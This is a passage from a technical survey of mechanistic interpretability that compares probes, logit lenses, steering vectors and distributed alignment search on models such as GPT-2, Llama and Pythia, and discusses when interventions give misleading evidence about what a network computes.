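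*Distributed alignment search* (DAS), the method of *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023), looks for such directions by gradient descent:

1. Multiply the base and source states by a rotation matrix $R$, which gives $z = Rh$ and $z' = Rh'$.
2. Replace the first $k$ entries of $z$ with those of $z'$.
3. Rotate the result back by multiplying it by $R^\top$, and let the rest of the network run.
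4. Compare the output with the algorithm's prediction, and adjust $R$ to reduce the cross-entropy.

The network's weights stay fixed. The researcher chooses $k$, the number of dimensions the variable may occupy, although the version in *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) learns $k$ too.

Like a probe, DAS requires a researcher to choose a property in advance, collect labelled examples and fit a small set of parameters to the states of a trained model. A probe for $S$ would train on states labelled 3 or 9, while DAS trains on pairs of inputs labelled with the output that should follow the swap, such as 12. The error depends on $R$ only through the later layers, so even a direction that predicts $S$ perfectly does not reduce the error if moving the state along it has no effect on the output. This is why the DAS direction for birth year in Llama 2 predicted the year less accurately than the least-squares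 probe but changed the model's answer far more.

DAS can also recover variables that researchers have found by other means. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, looked in GPT-2 small for a single direction that encodes which of the two names comes first. At the last position of the sentence, IIA was about 11% just before layer 8 (counting from zero), 48% in the output of that layer's attention block, and 69% after the whole layer. Two of the S-inhibition heads are in that layer, and leaving them out lowered IIA the most. But no single head exceeded 0% by itself, so the information about name order seems to be spread over several heads. These results agree with the circuit that Wang and colleagues found by patching.

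### A swap that works by the wrong route

For a swap along some direction to change the answer, the two inputs must differ along that direction, and moving along it must affect the output. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show that a direction can get these two properties from two unrelated sources. Their simplest example is a network that copies its input $x$ to its output $y$ through three hidden units:

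$$h = (x, 0, x), \qquad y = 2h_2 + h_3$$

The first unit has no effect on the output. The second is zero for every input, but it would affect the output if it were nonzero. The third carries the signal. Let the base be 1 and the source 5, so that the states are $(1, 0, 1)$ and $(5, 0, 5)$. Replacing the base's third unit with the source's changes the output to 5, as it should.

Swapping the component along $(1, 1, 0)$ also changes the output to 5. The two inputs differ along this direction because their first units differ, and the swap splits that difference between the first two units. The state becomes $(3, 2, 1)$, and $y = 2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$. The third unit still holds 1, so the change comes entirely from the second unit, which is inactive on every real input. Both swaps match the algorithm perfectly, so nothing in DAS favors the third unit.

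MLPs in transformers leave plenty of room for such combinations. In GPT-2 small, the second matrix of an MLP maps 3,072 hidden units to 768 numbers, so it maps at least 2,304 dimensions to zero. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to find one direction for name position in the MLP of layer 8 and another in the residual stream after that layer. Wang and colleagues had attributed no significant role to that MLP. From the MLP direction, Makelov and colleagues then removed the part that the second matrix maps to zero. Every direction in the residual stream can affect some later computation, so from that direction they removed the part that doesn't affect the three name movers' queries.

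| What they swapped | Fall in the logit difference | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| MLP: all hidden units | −8% | 0.0% |
| MLP: direction found by DAS | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| MLP: same direction, without the ignored part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Residual stream: whole state | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Residual stream: direction found by DAS | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Residual stream: same direction, without the ignored part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

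A fall of more than 100% means the model came to prefer the wrong name on average. Swapping the whole MLP slightly strengthened the model's preference for the right name, but swapping one direction within the MLP almost halved that preference. Removing the ignored part eliminated most of that effect. Overfitting is unlikely to explain this, because the test sentences used names, objects and templates absent from the training data. Makelov and colleagues even found an effective direction after replacing the MLP's weights with random matrices.

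They found the same pattern for facts. In GPT-2 XL, DAS could find a direction in an MLP that changed the model's completion of "The Eiffel Tower is in" from Paris to Rome, although swapping the MLP's whole activation did almost nothing. They also showed that rewriting an MLP's weights to change a fact is roughly equivalent to intervening on one such direction. That would explain why Hase and colleagues could edit facts in layers where causal tracing had not located them.

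### Is it an illusion?

Wu and colleagues, several of whom developed DAS, object to calling this an illusion. They argue that inputs naturally make activations vary along directions that the next matrix ignores, so even a correct direction will usually have an ignored part. In the three-unit network, they applied the removal test to the third unit, which Makelov and colleagues regard as the correct one. Removing the ignored part of that unit's direction, $(0, 0, 1)$, leaves $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$, and swapping along that vector changes the output only to 1.8.

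That figure depends on using the vector at its reduced length. Wu and colleagues say that Makelov and colleagues' code rescales such vectors to length one. Rescaling removes the discrepancy, because the state becomes $(1, 1.6, 1.8)$ and the output is 5, although Wu and colleagues expect it to make the discrepancy worse. The suspicious direction $(1, 1, 0)$ also passes, because removing and rescaling it leaves the same vector. The test therefore cannot tell the two directions apart in a network this small. Makelov and colleagues call the distinction artificial in this example, because rotating the hidden units would exchange the two directions' roles. Their case depends on real models, where the same rotation would have to mix an MLP's hidden units with the residual stream.

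Wu and colleagues also doubt the evidence from GPT-2. The direction in the MLP changed 4.2% of answers in a model that does the task correctly 91.6% of the time, and they regard this as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components often contribute to the same task, so one that consistently moves the model halfway to another answer matters. The direction has a real effect of roughly 1.6 logits, which is 46.7% of the usual logit difference of about 3.5. Still, a researcher who insisted on a high interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) would have rejected this direction and accepted the one in the residual stream.

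The directions for facts changed the answers, but Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues point out that such a direction only has to match a trivial algorithm that always returns the source's answer. They recommend training on many examples and testing on others. This is sensible for any method with trained parameters. However, Makelov and colleagues had already done it for the names, and the direction in the MLP still worked through its ignored part.

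### If the map can be anything, so can the algorithm

A rotation can find only variables that lie along straight directions, and models do not store everything that way, as the circle for the days of the week shows. It may therefore seem reasonable to replace $R$ with a more flexible function $\varphi$, as long as it is invertible, so that one can swap coordinates of $\varphi(h)$ and then return to an ordinary hidden state. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if $\varphi$ can be any such function, causal abstraction places almost no constraint on the algorithm. Any algorithm for a task is then an abstraction of any network that meets five conditions:

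1. The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
2. At every layer, different inputs produce different hidden states.
3. At every layer, there is some hidden state that would produce each possible output.
4. The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's variables.
5. The network solves the task.

The theorem covers swaps of values that come from actual inputs, which are the ones researchers use in practice.

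The sum of three numbers shows roughly how this is possible. Pimentel and colleagues used the second condition to argue that a hidden state contains as much information as the text. Here it lets $\varphi$ identify the input from the state, calculate $a + b$ itself, and put the result in a separate coordinate. For the base (1, 2, 3), the coordinates could be 3 and a code for that input. Swapping in the first coordinate from (4, 5, 6) changes them to 9 and the code for (1, 2, 3). No input produces this combination, so the inverse of $\varphi$ can send it to any unused state from which the network outputs 12. If the source is (2, 1, 7), $a + b$ is again 3 and the swap changes nothing. The network must then give the right answer without help from $\varphi$, which is why the fifth condition is necessary.

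Untrained networks fail the fifth condition, so the theorem does not apply to them. Sutter and colleagues tested them experimentally, using invertible neural networks as maps. In their main task, a small network received two pairs of vectors and had to distinguish cases where both pairs match or neither does from cases where only one does. With the most flexible map, IIA exceeded 80% even when the network had random weights. They also tested Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters on the indirect-object task. The algorithm for this task had one variable, which recorded whether the names occur in the order ABAB or ABBA. With a nonlinear map, IIA reached 100% in models with random weights, which cannot do the task. The two smallest models never learned the task even after full training, but the researchers could still align the algorithm with them.

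The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task around training step 3,000. An eight-layer map gave nearly perfect IIA from the start of training, while maps with one or two layers reached perfect IIA only later. Linear maps came close to perfect IIA only in the fully trained model. Sutter and colleagues say they cannot formally justify the intuition that this makes linear maps more trustworthy. Even the linear maps sometimes had a higher IIA than the model's accuracy on the task, which suggests that they too had learned part of the task.

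Hewitt and Liang's control tasks addressed the same problem in probing, where a strong probe can learn the task from a state that merely identifies the word. The problem remains for interventions when the map is flexible, although they were supposed to solve it by making the network itself produce the answer. A flexible map can calculate the variable and then choose a state that makes the network give the required output. The experiment then shows that the later layers respond to that state in the right way, but not that the network ever computes the variable. As with usable information, the result depends on what one allows, so an algorithm may be an abstraction of a network under one set of maps and not under another.

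The best reply to the theorem is that it guarantees only that a map exists, not that anyone can learn it from limited data or that it will work on new inputs. When Sutter and colleagues trained a map on one set of names and tested it on another, its IIA on the new names was low. A map that captured how the model represents word order should not depend on particular names. However, they also report that other learned maps worked on unseen test data. Ordinary held-out examples are therefore a weaker safeguard than examples that differ from the training data in a way that is irrelevant to the algorithm.

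### Linear maps can connect unrelated directions

Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) show in *Parasite Features* that restricting the map to linear functions does not solve the problem either. They ask whether one could "find" a variable that makes a model choose a singular verb after "the man" and a plural verb after "the woman", a rule that no competent model of English follows.

Suppose that a state has two entries. The first, $g$, is −1 for a man and 1 for a woman, and later layers ignore it. The second, $n$, is −1 for a singular subject, and later layers choose a plural verb if $n$ is positive. Consider the invertible linear map

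$$z_1 = g, \qquad z_2 = n - 2g$$

For "the man", the coordinates are $(-1, 1)$, and for "the woman" they are $(1, -3)$. Copying $z_1$ from the woman to the man gives $(1, 1)$. Since $n = z_2 + 2z_1$, the state now has $n = 3$, and the model outputs "the man are". The map combines a direction that distinguishes the inputs with one that controls the verb, creating a *parasite feature*. A rotation could not change the verb here, because it can raise $n$ from −1 to at most 0. But Sutter and colleagues prove that rotations can also produce parasite features under stricter conditions.

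On other inputs, the model may constantly use the direction that controls the verb, unlike the silent unit in Makelov and colleagues' example. The edited state can then resemble common natural states, so measuring its distance from natural states may not reveal the problem.

They found such features in practice with a map that rotates the state and then applies a linear map to just two coordinates, which makes it barely more flexible than a rotation. They tested the false rule about gender in Pythia 1B and also studied a more plausible variable, the carry in two-digit addition. Llama 3.1 8B answers 91 to "The sum of 27 and 64 is". If a researcher replaces the carry in this sum with the one from 18 + 11, where there is nothing to carry, the answer should be 81. Searches with rotations had failed to find a carry variable that behaves this way, but a search with the more flexible map succeeded.

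Several checks suggest that Llama does not use what the map found. The direction that separated sums with a carry from sums without one was at right angles to the direction that changed the answer by 10. The map could also tie the carry to changes other than 10, which no method of addition would require. Removing both dimensions lowered the model's accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing random pairs left it at 99.1% on average. Sutter and colleagues acknowledge that other parts of the model might have compensated for the loss, but together the checks make a real carry variable at that location unlikely. For ordinary subject-verb agreement, by contrast, singular and plural sentences already lay in the regions that produced singular and plural verbs.

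### Evidence beyond a high score

The carry experiment suggests comparing the proposed algorithm with one that the network certainly does not run. If the same kind of map, trained the same way, can also align the network with a nonsensical rule about gender and verbs, its success with a sensible rule is weak evidence that the network runs that rule. An untrained network provides a similar baseline. Arora and colleagues have adapted Hewitt and Liang's control tasks to causal abstraction for this purpose.

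A low score also needs investigation, because an average can hide where an algorithm fails. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) sorts inputs into groups within which the variable can be swapped successfully, and trains a classifier to recognise the groups. Suppose the algorithm is right for 80% of inputs, and a swap works only if both inputs are among them. The IIA on random pairs is then $0.8 \times 0.8 = 64\%$. A researcher might discard the algorithm based on that score alone, but could use the groups to look for what the remaining inputs have in common and revise the algorithm. Repeating this procedure improved the algorithm step by step in a toy logic task.

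*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) develops statistical guarantees for such scores that hold no matter when a researcher stops testing. They protect against mistaking luck for agreement, but they would not expose a parasite feature, which can pass every swap in the population the researcher samples from.

*Position* (2026) argues that anyone who makes a causal claim about a network should state the assumptions it relies on. Activation patching assumes, among other things, that the patch does not activate normally dormant circuits, though Makelov and colleagues found that it can. Causal abstraction assumes that the correspondence between the network and the algorithm survives the intervention. Stating such assumptions tells other researchers what to test. In particular, researchers should specify which maps between the network and the algorithm their search allowed, because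 an unrestricted search would almost certainly have found a match.

The most convincing evidence connects the variable to the parts of the network that write and read it. Makelov and colleagues did this for the direction they found with DAS in GPT-2's residual stream. They used the gradient of the name movers' attention to calculate separately which direction would most shift that attention from one name to the other. The two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for random directions. They also confirmed that the S-inhibition heads write to the DAS direction. These checks were possible because Wang and colleagues had already identified both groups of heads. Most behaviours of larger models have no known circuit to check against.

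## What happens when readouts and interventions are tried on the same model?

When nobody knows the circuit behind a behaviour, a researcher can still apply a readout and an intervention to the same model and compare the results. In Othello-GPT, editing the board that a probe had found changed the network's moves, so the two agreed. They disagreed in Llama 2, where intervening with the probe that best predicted birth years had practically no effect on the model's answers. Newer studies have compared the two kinds of method across many tasks or models and found that they often disagree, though some of the disagreement comes from how researchers scored them.

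### Steering toward answers that a lens cannot find

Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, studied *function vectors*, which steer a model toward performing a task rather than giving a particular answer. To make one for naming capitals, Nadaf ran prompts that began with five worked examples and then the same questions without examples. The function vector is the difference between the average hidden states at the last token:

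$$f = \mathbb{E}[h_{\text{with examples}}] - \mathbb{E}[h_{\text{without examples}}]$$

Adding a multiple of $f$ to the hidden state of a new question should have roughly the same effect as giving the model the examples. Nadaf tried this on 12 tasks, such as naming capitals, antonyms and plurals, each worded in eight ways. The models were the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B.

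For the readout, Nadaf applied the logit lens at every layer and checked whether the first token of the correct answer was among the top ten. Each method counted as successful if it was right more than 10% of the time. The table shows how many task and model combinations had each result.

| | Steering succeeds | Steering fails |
|---|---|---|
| Lens finds the answer | 58 | 3 |
| Lens does not find it | 10 | 1 |

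Steering worked where the lens failed more often than the reverse, although Nadaf had expected the opposite. Steering the Llama base model after layer 4 produced the right capital 88.0% of the time with the best of eight wordings, and 66.5% of the time on average across all eight. The logit lens found the capital only 5.6% of the time at its best layer, and so did a version of the tuned lens.

These lens readings came from prompts without steering, on which the model named the right capital only 8% of the time. At the last layer, the logit lens just shows the model's next-token prediction, so we should expect a low score on these prompts. The low score therefore doesn't show that the hidden state contains the capital in a form that the lenses can't read.

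Nadaf also read the hidden states after steering. In the instruction-tuned Mistral model, steering raised the lens's accuracy on the colours of objects from 1.2% to 91.8%, so the answer became readable once the model was doing the task. But in the Llama base model, the lens's accuracy on capitals never rose above 7.8%, even at the last layer.

Different scoring rules probably explain part of this. A steered answer counted as correct if the capital appeared anywhere in the first five generated tokens, but the lens was scored correct only if the capital's first token was among its candidates for the very next token. If the model began with a quotation mark, steering could succeed while the lens failed. The mismatch also shows up in a task that asked for the first letter of a word. The unsteered Llama base model was right 17% of the time, but the lens found the letter 0% of the time at every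 layer, including the last. The correct letters must have come later in the output, or as different tokens from the ones Nadaf checked.

### A vector for a task does not have to contain the answer

Even with matched scoring, we shouldn't expect to read the answer from a function vector. Suppose a hidden state has two entries. The first, $c$, is $+1$ if the prompt mentions France and $-1$ if it mentions Japan. The second, $\tau$, is 1 if the model is supposed to name a capital and 0 otherwise. Later layers compute

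$$\text{logit(Paris)} - \text{logit(Tokyo)} = 4c\tau$$

Without examples, $\tau = 0$ and the model scores the two cities equally. Adding $f = (0, 1)$ changes the difference to $+4$ for France and $-4$ for Japan, so the model is right both times. Because $f$ is the same vector in both cases, it cannot contain either capital. The information about the country was already in the state before $f$ was added, and a probe for $c$ would have found it.

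Nadaf's results are consistent with this. When Nadaf projected the function vectors onto the vocabulary, correct answers made up only 0.3% to 3.5% of the top 50 tokens, depending on the model, even for vectors that steered with more than 90% accuracy. Nadaf plausibly concludes that function vectors encode instructions rather than answers. The answers may be computed only in later layers, so this doesn't show that they are present in the early layers but hidden from every readout.

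Nadaf's attempts to rule out a weak readout are less convincing. The translators in this version of the tuned lens could only multiply each entry of the state by a factor and add a constant, so they couldn't move information from one entry to another. They couldn't reproduce the 90-degree rotation by later layers in the earlier example, which moves the content of the second entry into the first. The translators also made the readings slightly worse on five of the six models. A tuned lens with full matrices might have done better.

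Nadaf then trained MLP probes and checked them with Hewitt and Liang's control tasks. The probes recovered the answer in five of the ten cases where steering had worked and the logit lens had failed. For capitals in the Llama base model, the right token was in the probe's top ten 39.6% of the time, compared with 12.5% for the control.

Nadaf describes the other five cases as invisible to every decoder. Three of them involve the colour task, which has only about eight possible answers. A probe that lists the common colours for every object will almost always include the right one, so a top-ten score can't show whether it has decoded the colour of a particular object. The MLP probes also missed answers that the simpler logit lens found. For plurals in the Llama base model, the logit lens scored 70.0% and the MLP probe 5.6%. This may be because Nadaf tested the probes on words that were not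 in their training data, and the plural of a new word is usually a label the probe was never trained on.

### Probe directions with almost no effect

Xun (2026), in *Lagged Coupling*, asked when in training a property becomes readable and when a researcher can use the same direction to steer the model. The experiments used six Pythia models, from 160 million to 12 billion parameters, each saved at eight points between training steps 1,000 and 143,000. On four kinds of question with a known answer, Xun measured:

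1. how well a linear probe recovered the correct label from the hidden state, as an AUROC;
2. how well the model's own output distinguished the same labels, using the logit of the designated answer minus the highest other logit;
3. how much that logit margin changed when Xun added the probe's weight vector, scaled to length one, to the hidden state, compared with random vectors of the same length.

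The probes had an AUROC of at least 0.990 at every model size from step 1,000 onward. The models' own outputs improved much more slowly. The AUROC of the 12-billion-parameter model's outputs rose from 0.524 to 0.909 over the course of training.

Steering hardly worked at any stage of training. In 43 of the 48 combinations of model and training step, its effect was within two standard deviations of the average for random vectors. In four others, all at step 1,000 or 2,000, steering moved the answer in the wrong direction. The only clear success was the largest model at step 8,000, with an effect of 2.49 standard deviations, which had disappeared by step 16,000.

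The paper's data do not show readable representations later becoming causal, although its subtitle says that representations "become readable before they become causal". If all 48 effects were random and normally distributed, we would expect about one to exceed two standard deviations in the right direction. Xun also warns against drawing conclusions from the single success. The four failures in the wrong direction are more than we would expect by chance, but they are not evidence of growing control.

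These results also don't rule out that the models use the property. A probe's weights may differ from the direction in which the property changes the hidden state. The length of the push matters too. In the largest model, the typical size of the hidden state's component along the probe direction grew from 0.038 at step 1,000 to 2.16 at the end of training, so a push of length one went from about 26 times the typical component to less than half of it. Xun tried several strengths and found no improvement. But the largest effect of a unit push in the study was 0.016 logits, about half the noise level for the largest model (0.033), so the experiment could have missed small real effects in that model.

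Steering experiments that use the same kind of probe can also work in one model and fail in another. Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, asked four newer models to write 500 stories each. They used another model to label the main events and trained linear probes to predict what kind of event would come next. One kind, a "social" event, changes the relations between characters. The probes predicted the next event better than classifiers trained on text embeddings of the story so far, so the probes were picking up information those classifiers had not extracted from the text.

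Jung and colleagues then steered two of the models along the probe's direction for social events. In OLMo 3.1 32B, steering raised or lowered the share of social events as intended. In Gemma 4 31B, it gave no comparable control, although Gemma's probes had the highest overall scores of the four models. They tested Gemma only in a pilot with 30 stories per condition, so steering at another layer or strength might have worked.

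Even the success in OLMo is hard to interpret. Steering worked both ways only when the push was 16 or 32 times the standard deviation of the hidden states along the steering direction, which takes the states far outside their normal range. The experiment shows that a strong push can change the story, but not that OLMo normally uses this direction to determine what happens next.

### Chameleon and BAGEL

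*Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models trained on images and text use visual representations even when a problem contains no image. Zhang and colleagues computed a direction $v$ by subtracting the average vector for images from the average vector for text and scaling the result to length one. They then removed some or all of the hidden state's component along $v$ and compared how much this lowered performance on spatial problems, such as following written directions through a grid, and on logic problems. If the model uses $v$ for spatial reasoning, removing it should lower performance more on the spatial problems.

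Chameleon-7B represents pieces of images as tokens alongside text tokens. Removing the whole component along the tested direction at layer 5 lowered the model's accuracy on the directions task by 27.6 percentage points and raised its accuracy on logical expressions by 5.6 points. None of 101 random directions had a comparable effect. A probe along the tested direction was also most accurate at the layer where removing that direction did the most damage.

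BAGEL processes images in one way when it interprets them and in another when it generates them, so Zhang and colleagues computed a direction for each. They removed half the component along each direction:

| BAGEL direction | Extra damage to spatial problems |
|---|---|
| From generating images | 16.8 points |
| From interpreting images | −10.9 points, not statistically significant |

A probe that used only the interpretation direction read spatial information with 73% accuracy, clearly better than probes using random directions. Yet removing that direction did not selectively damage spatial reasoning. When Zhang and colleagues removed up to 32 dimensions at once, performance fell at least as much on logic problems as on spatial ones. The information may be spread over directions that the model also uses for other purposes.

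The generation direction worked better, though it isn't specific to space. Removing half of that component also lowered BAGEL's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, by 53.6 points.

Results from a larger Chameleon model show that a failed intervention can mislead. In Chameleon-30B, Zhang and colleagues first computed the direction without passing real images through the model, and removing it had no selective effect in any of 19 settings. When they recomputed the direction from real images, removing it from the middle layers lowered performance on spatial problems by 33.2 points more than on logic problems. If they had stopped after the first attempt, they might have concluded that the larger model did not use visual representations for these problems.

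### When readouts and swaps agree

Readouts and interventions agree most clearly in small models whose intermediate answers researchers can calculate. Liang and colleagues trained one type of looped transformer that follows a chain of relations and stores each intermediate entity at a different position. On chains longer than any in training, the logit lens still gave the correct intermediate entities a probability of about 0.9 or more. When the researchers replaced the state at the fifth position with one from a chain that started elsewhere, the next entity changed as predicted in 90.6% of cases and the final answer did so in 73.4%.

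They also found a direction that controls whether the model uses a relation, without specifying which relation it is. In their other type of looped transformer, the state at a relation's position changes after the model has applied that relation. If a researcher replaces the state at the position of "is the capital of" with its later, used version just before the model applies the relation, the model tends to skip it. In one test, such a replacement reduced the share of correct steps to 9.4%. Adding the average difference between unused and used states restored it to 93.8%, while adding a random vector of the same length did not help.

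The same vector worked at different positions and for different relations, so it could not have supplied the relation. Like a function vector, it made the model use information already available. Someone who looked only for names of relations or entities in that vector might wrongly conclude that it was meaningless.

### What do benchmarks reward?

These studies use such different tasks and measures that comparing their scores can't show which methods are better. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe, 2025) introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which applies the same tests to each method across four tasks and five models. It has one track for finding circuits and another for finding variables.

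In the circuit track, each method ranks the model's components or the connections between them. The benchmark builds circuits of different sizes from the ranking, plots their faithfulness against their size, and uses the area under the curve as the score. A method does well if its small circuits reproduce the model's behaviour. Two kinds of method scored highest: attribution methods, such as attribution patching, and mask optimisation, which trains a setting for each part to determine whether it stays in the circuit.

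In the variable track, a method has to find where the model stores a variable and how to separate it from the rest of the hidden state. The benchmark then tests whether changing the variable changes the output as expected. Distributed alignment search (DAS) did best. Mueller and colleagues also tested sparse autoencoders, networks that learn without labels to rewrite a hidden state as a sum of a few features. Those features did no better than the model's individual neurons.

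Nobody has an independent record of the right circuit or variable for a trained language model, so the benchmark judges methods by how the model behaves under interventions. This is a sensible way to test whether a model uses a circuit or variable, but it favours methods trained for the same goal. DAS is trained on examples of the output that should follow a swap, which is very close to what the benchmark measures. A sparse autoencoder is trained only to reconstruct hidden states, with no information about which variable the benchmark will test.

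The best method can change with the standard used to judge it, as it did for the birth-year directions in Llama 2 and the three vocabulary lenses. The benchmark's ranking is therefore useful for choosing a way to intervene, but much less useful for choosing a detector.

Researchers improved on the original results in a competition later that year. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that combining several methods and filtering out components with unstable effects worked particularly well for finding circuits. Nonlinear methods substantially improved the results for finding variables. This improvement is harder to interpret, because Sutter and colleagues found that flexible nonlinear maps can pass swap tests even on networks with random weights. Scores on untrained copies of the models would be a useful baseline.

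### What each combination of results supports

A readout and an intervention can each succeed or fail, which gives four combinations:

| Readout | Intervention | Example | What the results support | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeds | Succeeds | Intermediate entities in Liang and colleagues' looped transformers | The state contains the information, and the model can use it there | Which algorithm uses it |
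| Succeeds | Fails | BAGEL's interpretation direction | The information is decodable and may be useful for monitoring | Whether the model uses it along another direction or at another location |
| Fails | Succeeds | Nadaf's function vectors | A researcher can control the behaviour from that location | Whether the model normally uses the same route, and what the vector represents |
| Fails | Fails | Putting words into capitals in the Mistral base model | These two methods did not work at the locations tested | Whether the information is absent or the methods were unsuitable |

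The first combination is the strongest if the readout and the intervention concern the same information, which they do not for a parasite feature. It is therefore better to change the variable to several values and check that each produces its own predicted answer than to show only that an edit has some effect. The swaps in Liang and colleagues' looped transformers meet this standard.

If both methods fail, a researcher should check whether the model can do the task at all. The Mistral base model, for example, put words into capitals correctly only 8% of the time, even with five worked examples in the prompt. It is therefore unsurprising that the lens and steering failed, and the cause may be the model more than the methods.

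### Why researchers usually start with readouts

A single run of a model produces hidden states at every layer, and a researcher can store them and apply many readouts. Each new steering strength or layer requires another run, and often new text. Nadaf estimated the computing time for each model on one H100 GPU:

| Step | Hours |
|---|---|
| Storing hidden states | 0.5 |
| Logit lens and vocabulary projections | 0.3 |
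| Training and testing the simplified tuned lens | 0.1 |
| Testing about 98,000 steering settings | 10–18 |

It therefore makes sense to use readouts to decide where to look and interventions to test the resulting hypotheses. But researchers who intervene only where a readout has succeeded will miss some effects, such as those in the ten combinations in Nadaf's study where steering worked but the logit lens did not.

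Using a readout to choose where to intervene might also lead to the wrong layer. In the cases where Nadaf could measure both, the answer first became readable with the logit lens a median of 12 layers after the best layer for steering. We should expect this if the steering vector starts a computation whose result appears later. Attribution patching is another way to choose locations that takes little compute, and it does not require the answer to be readable there.
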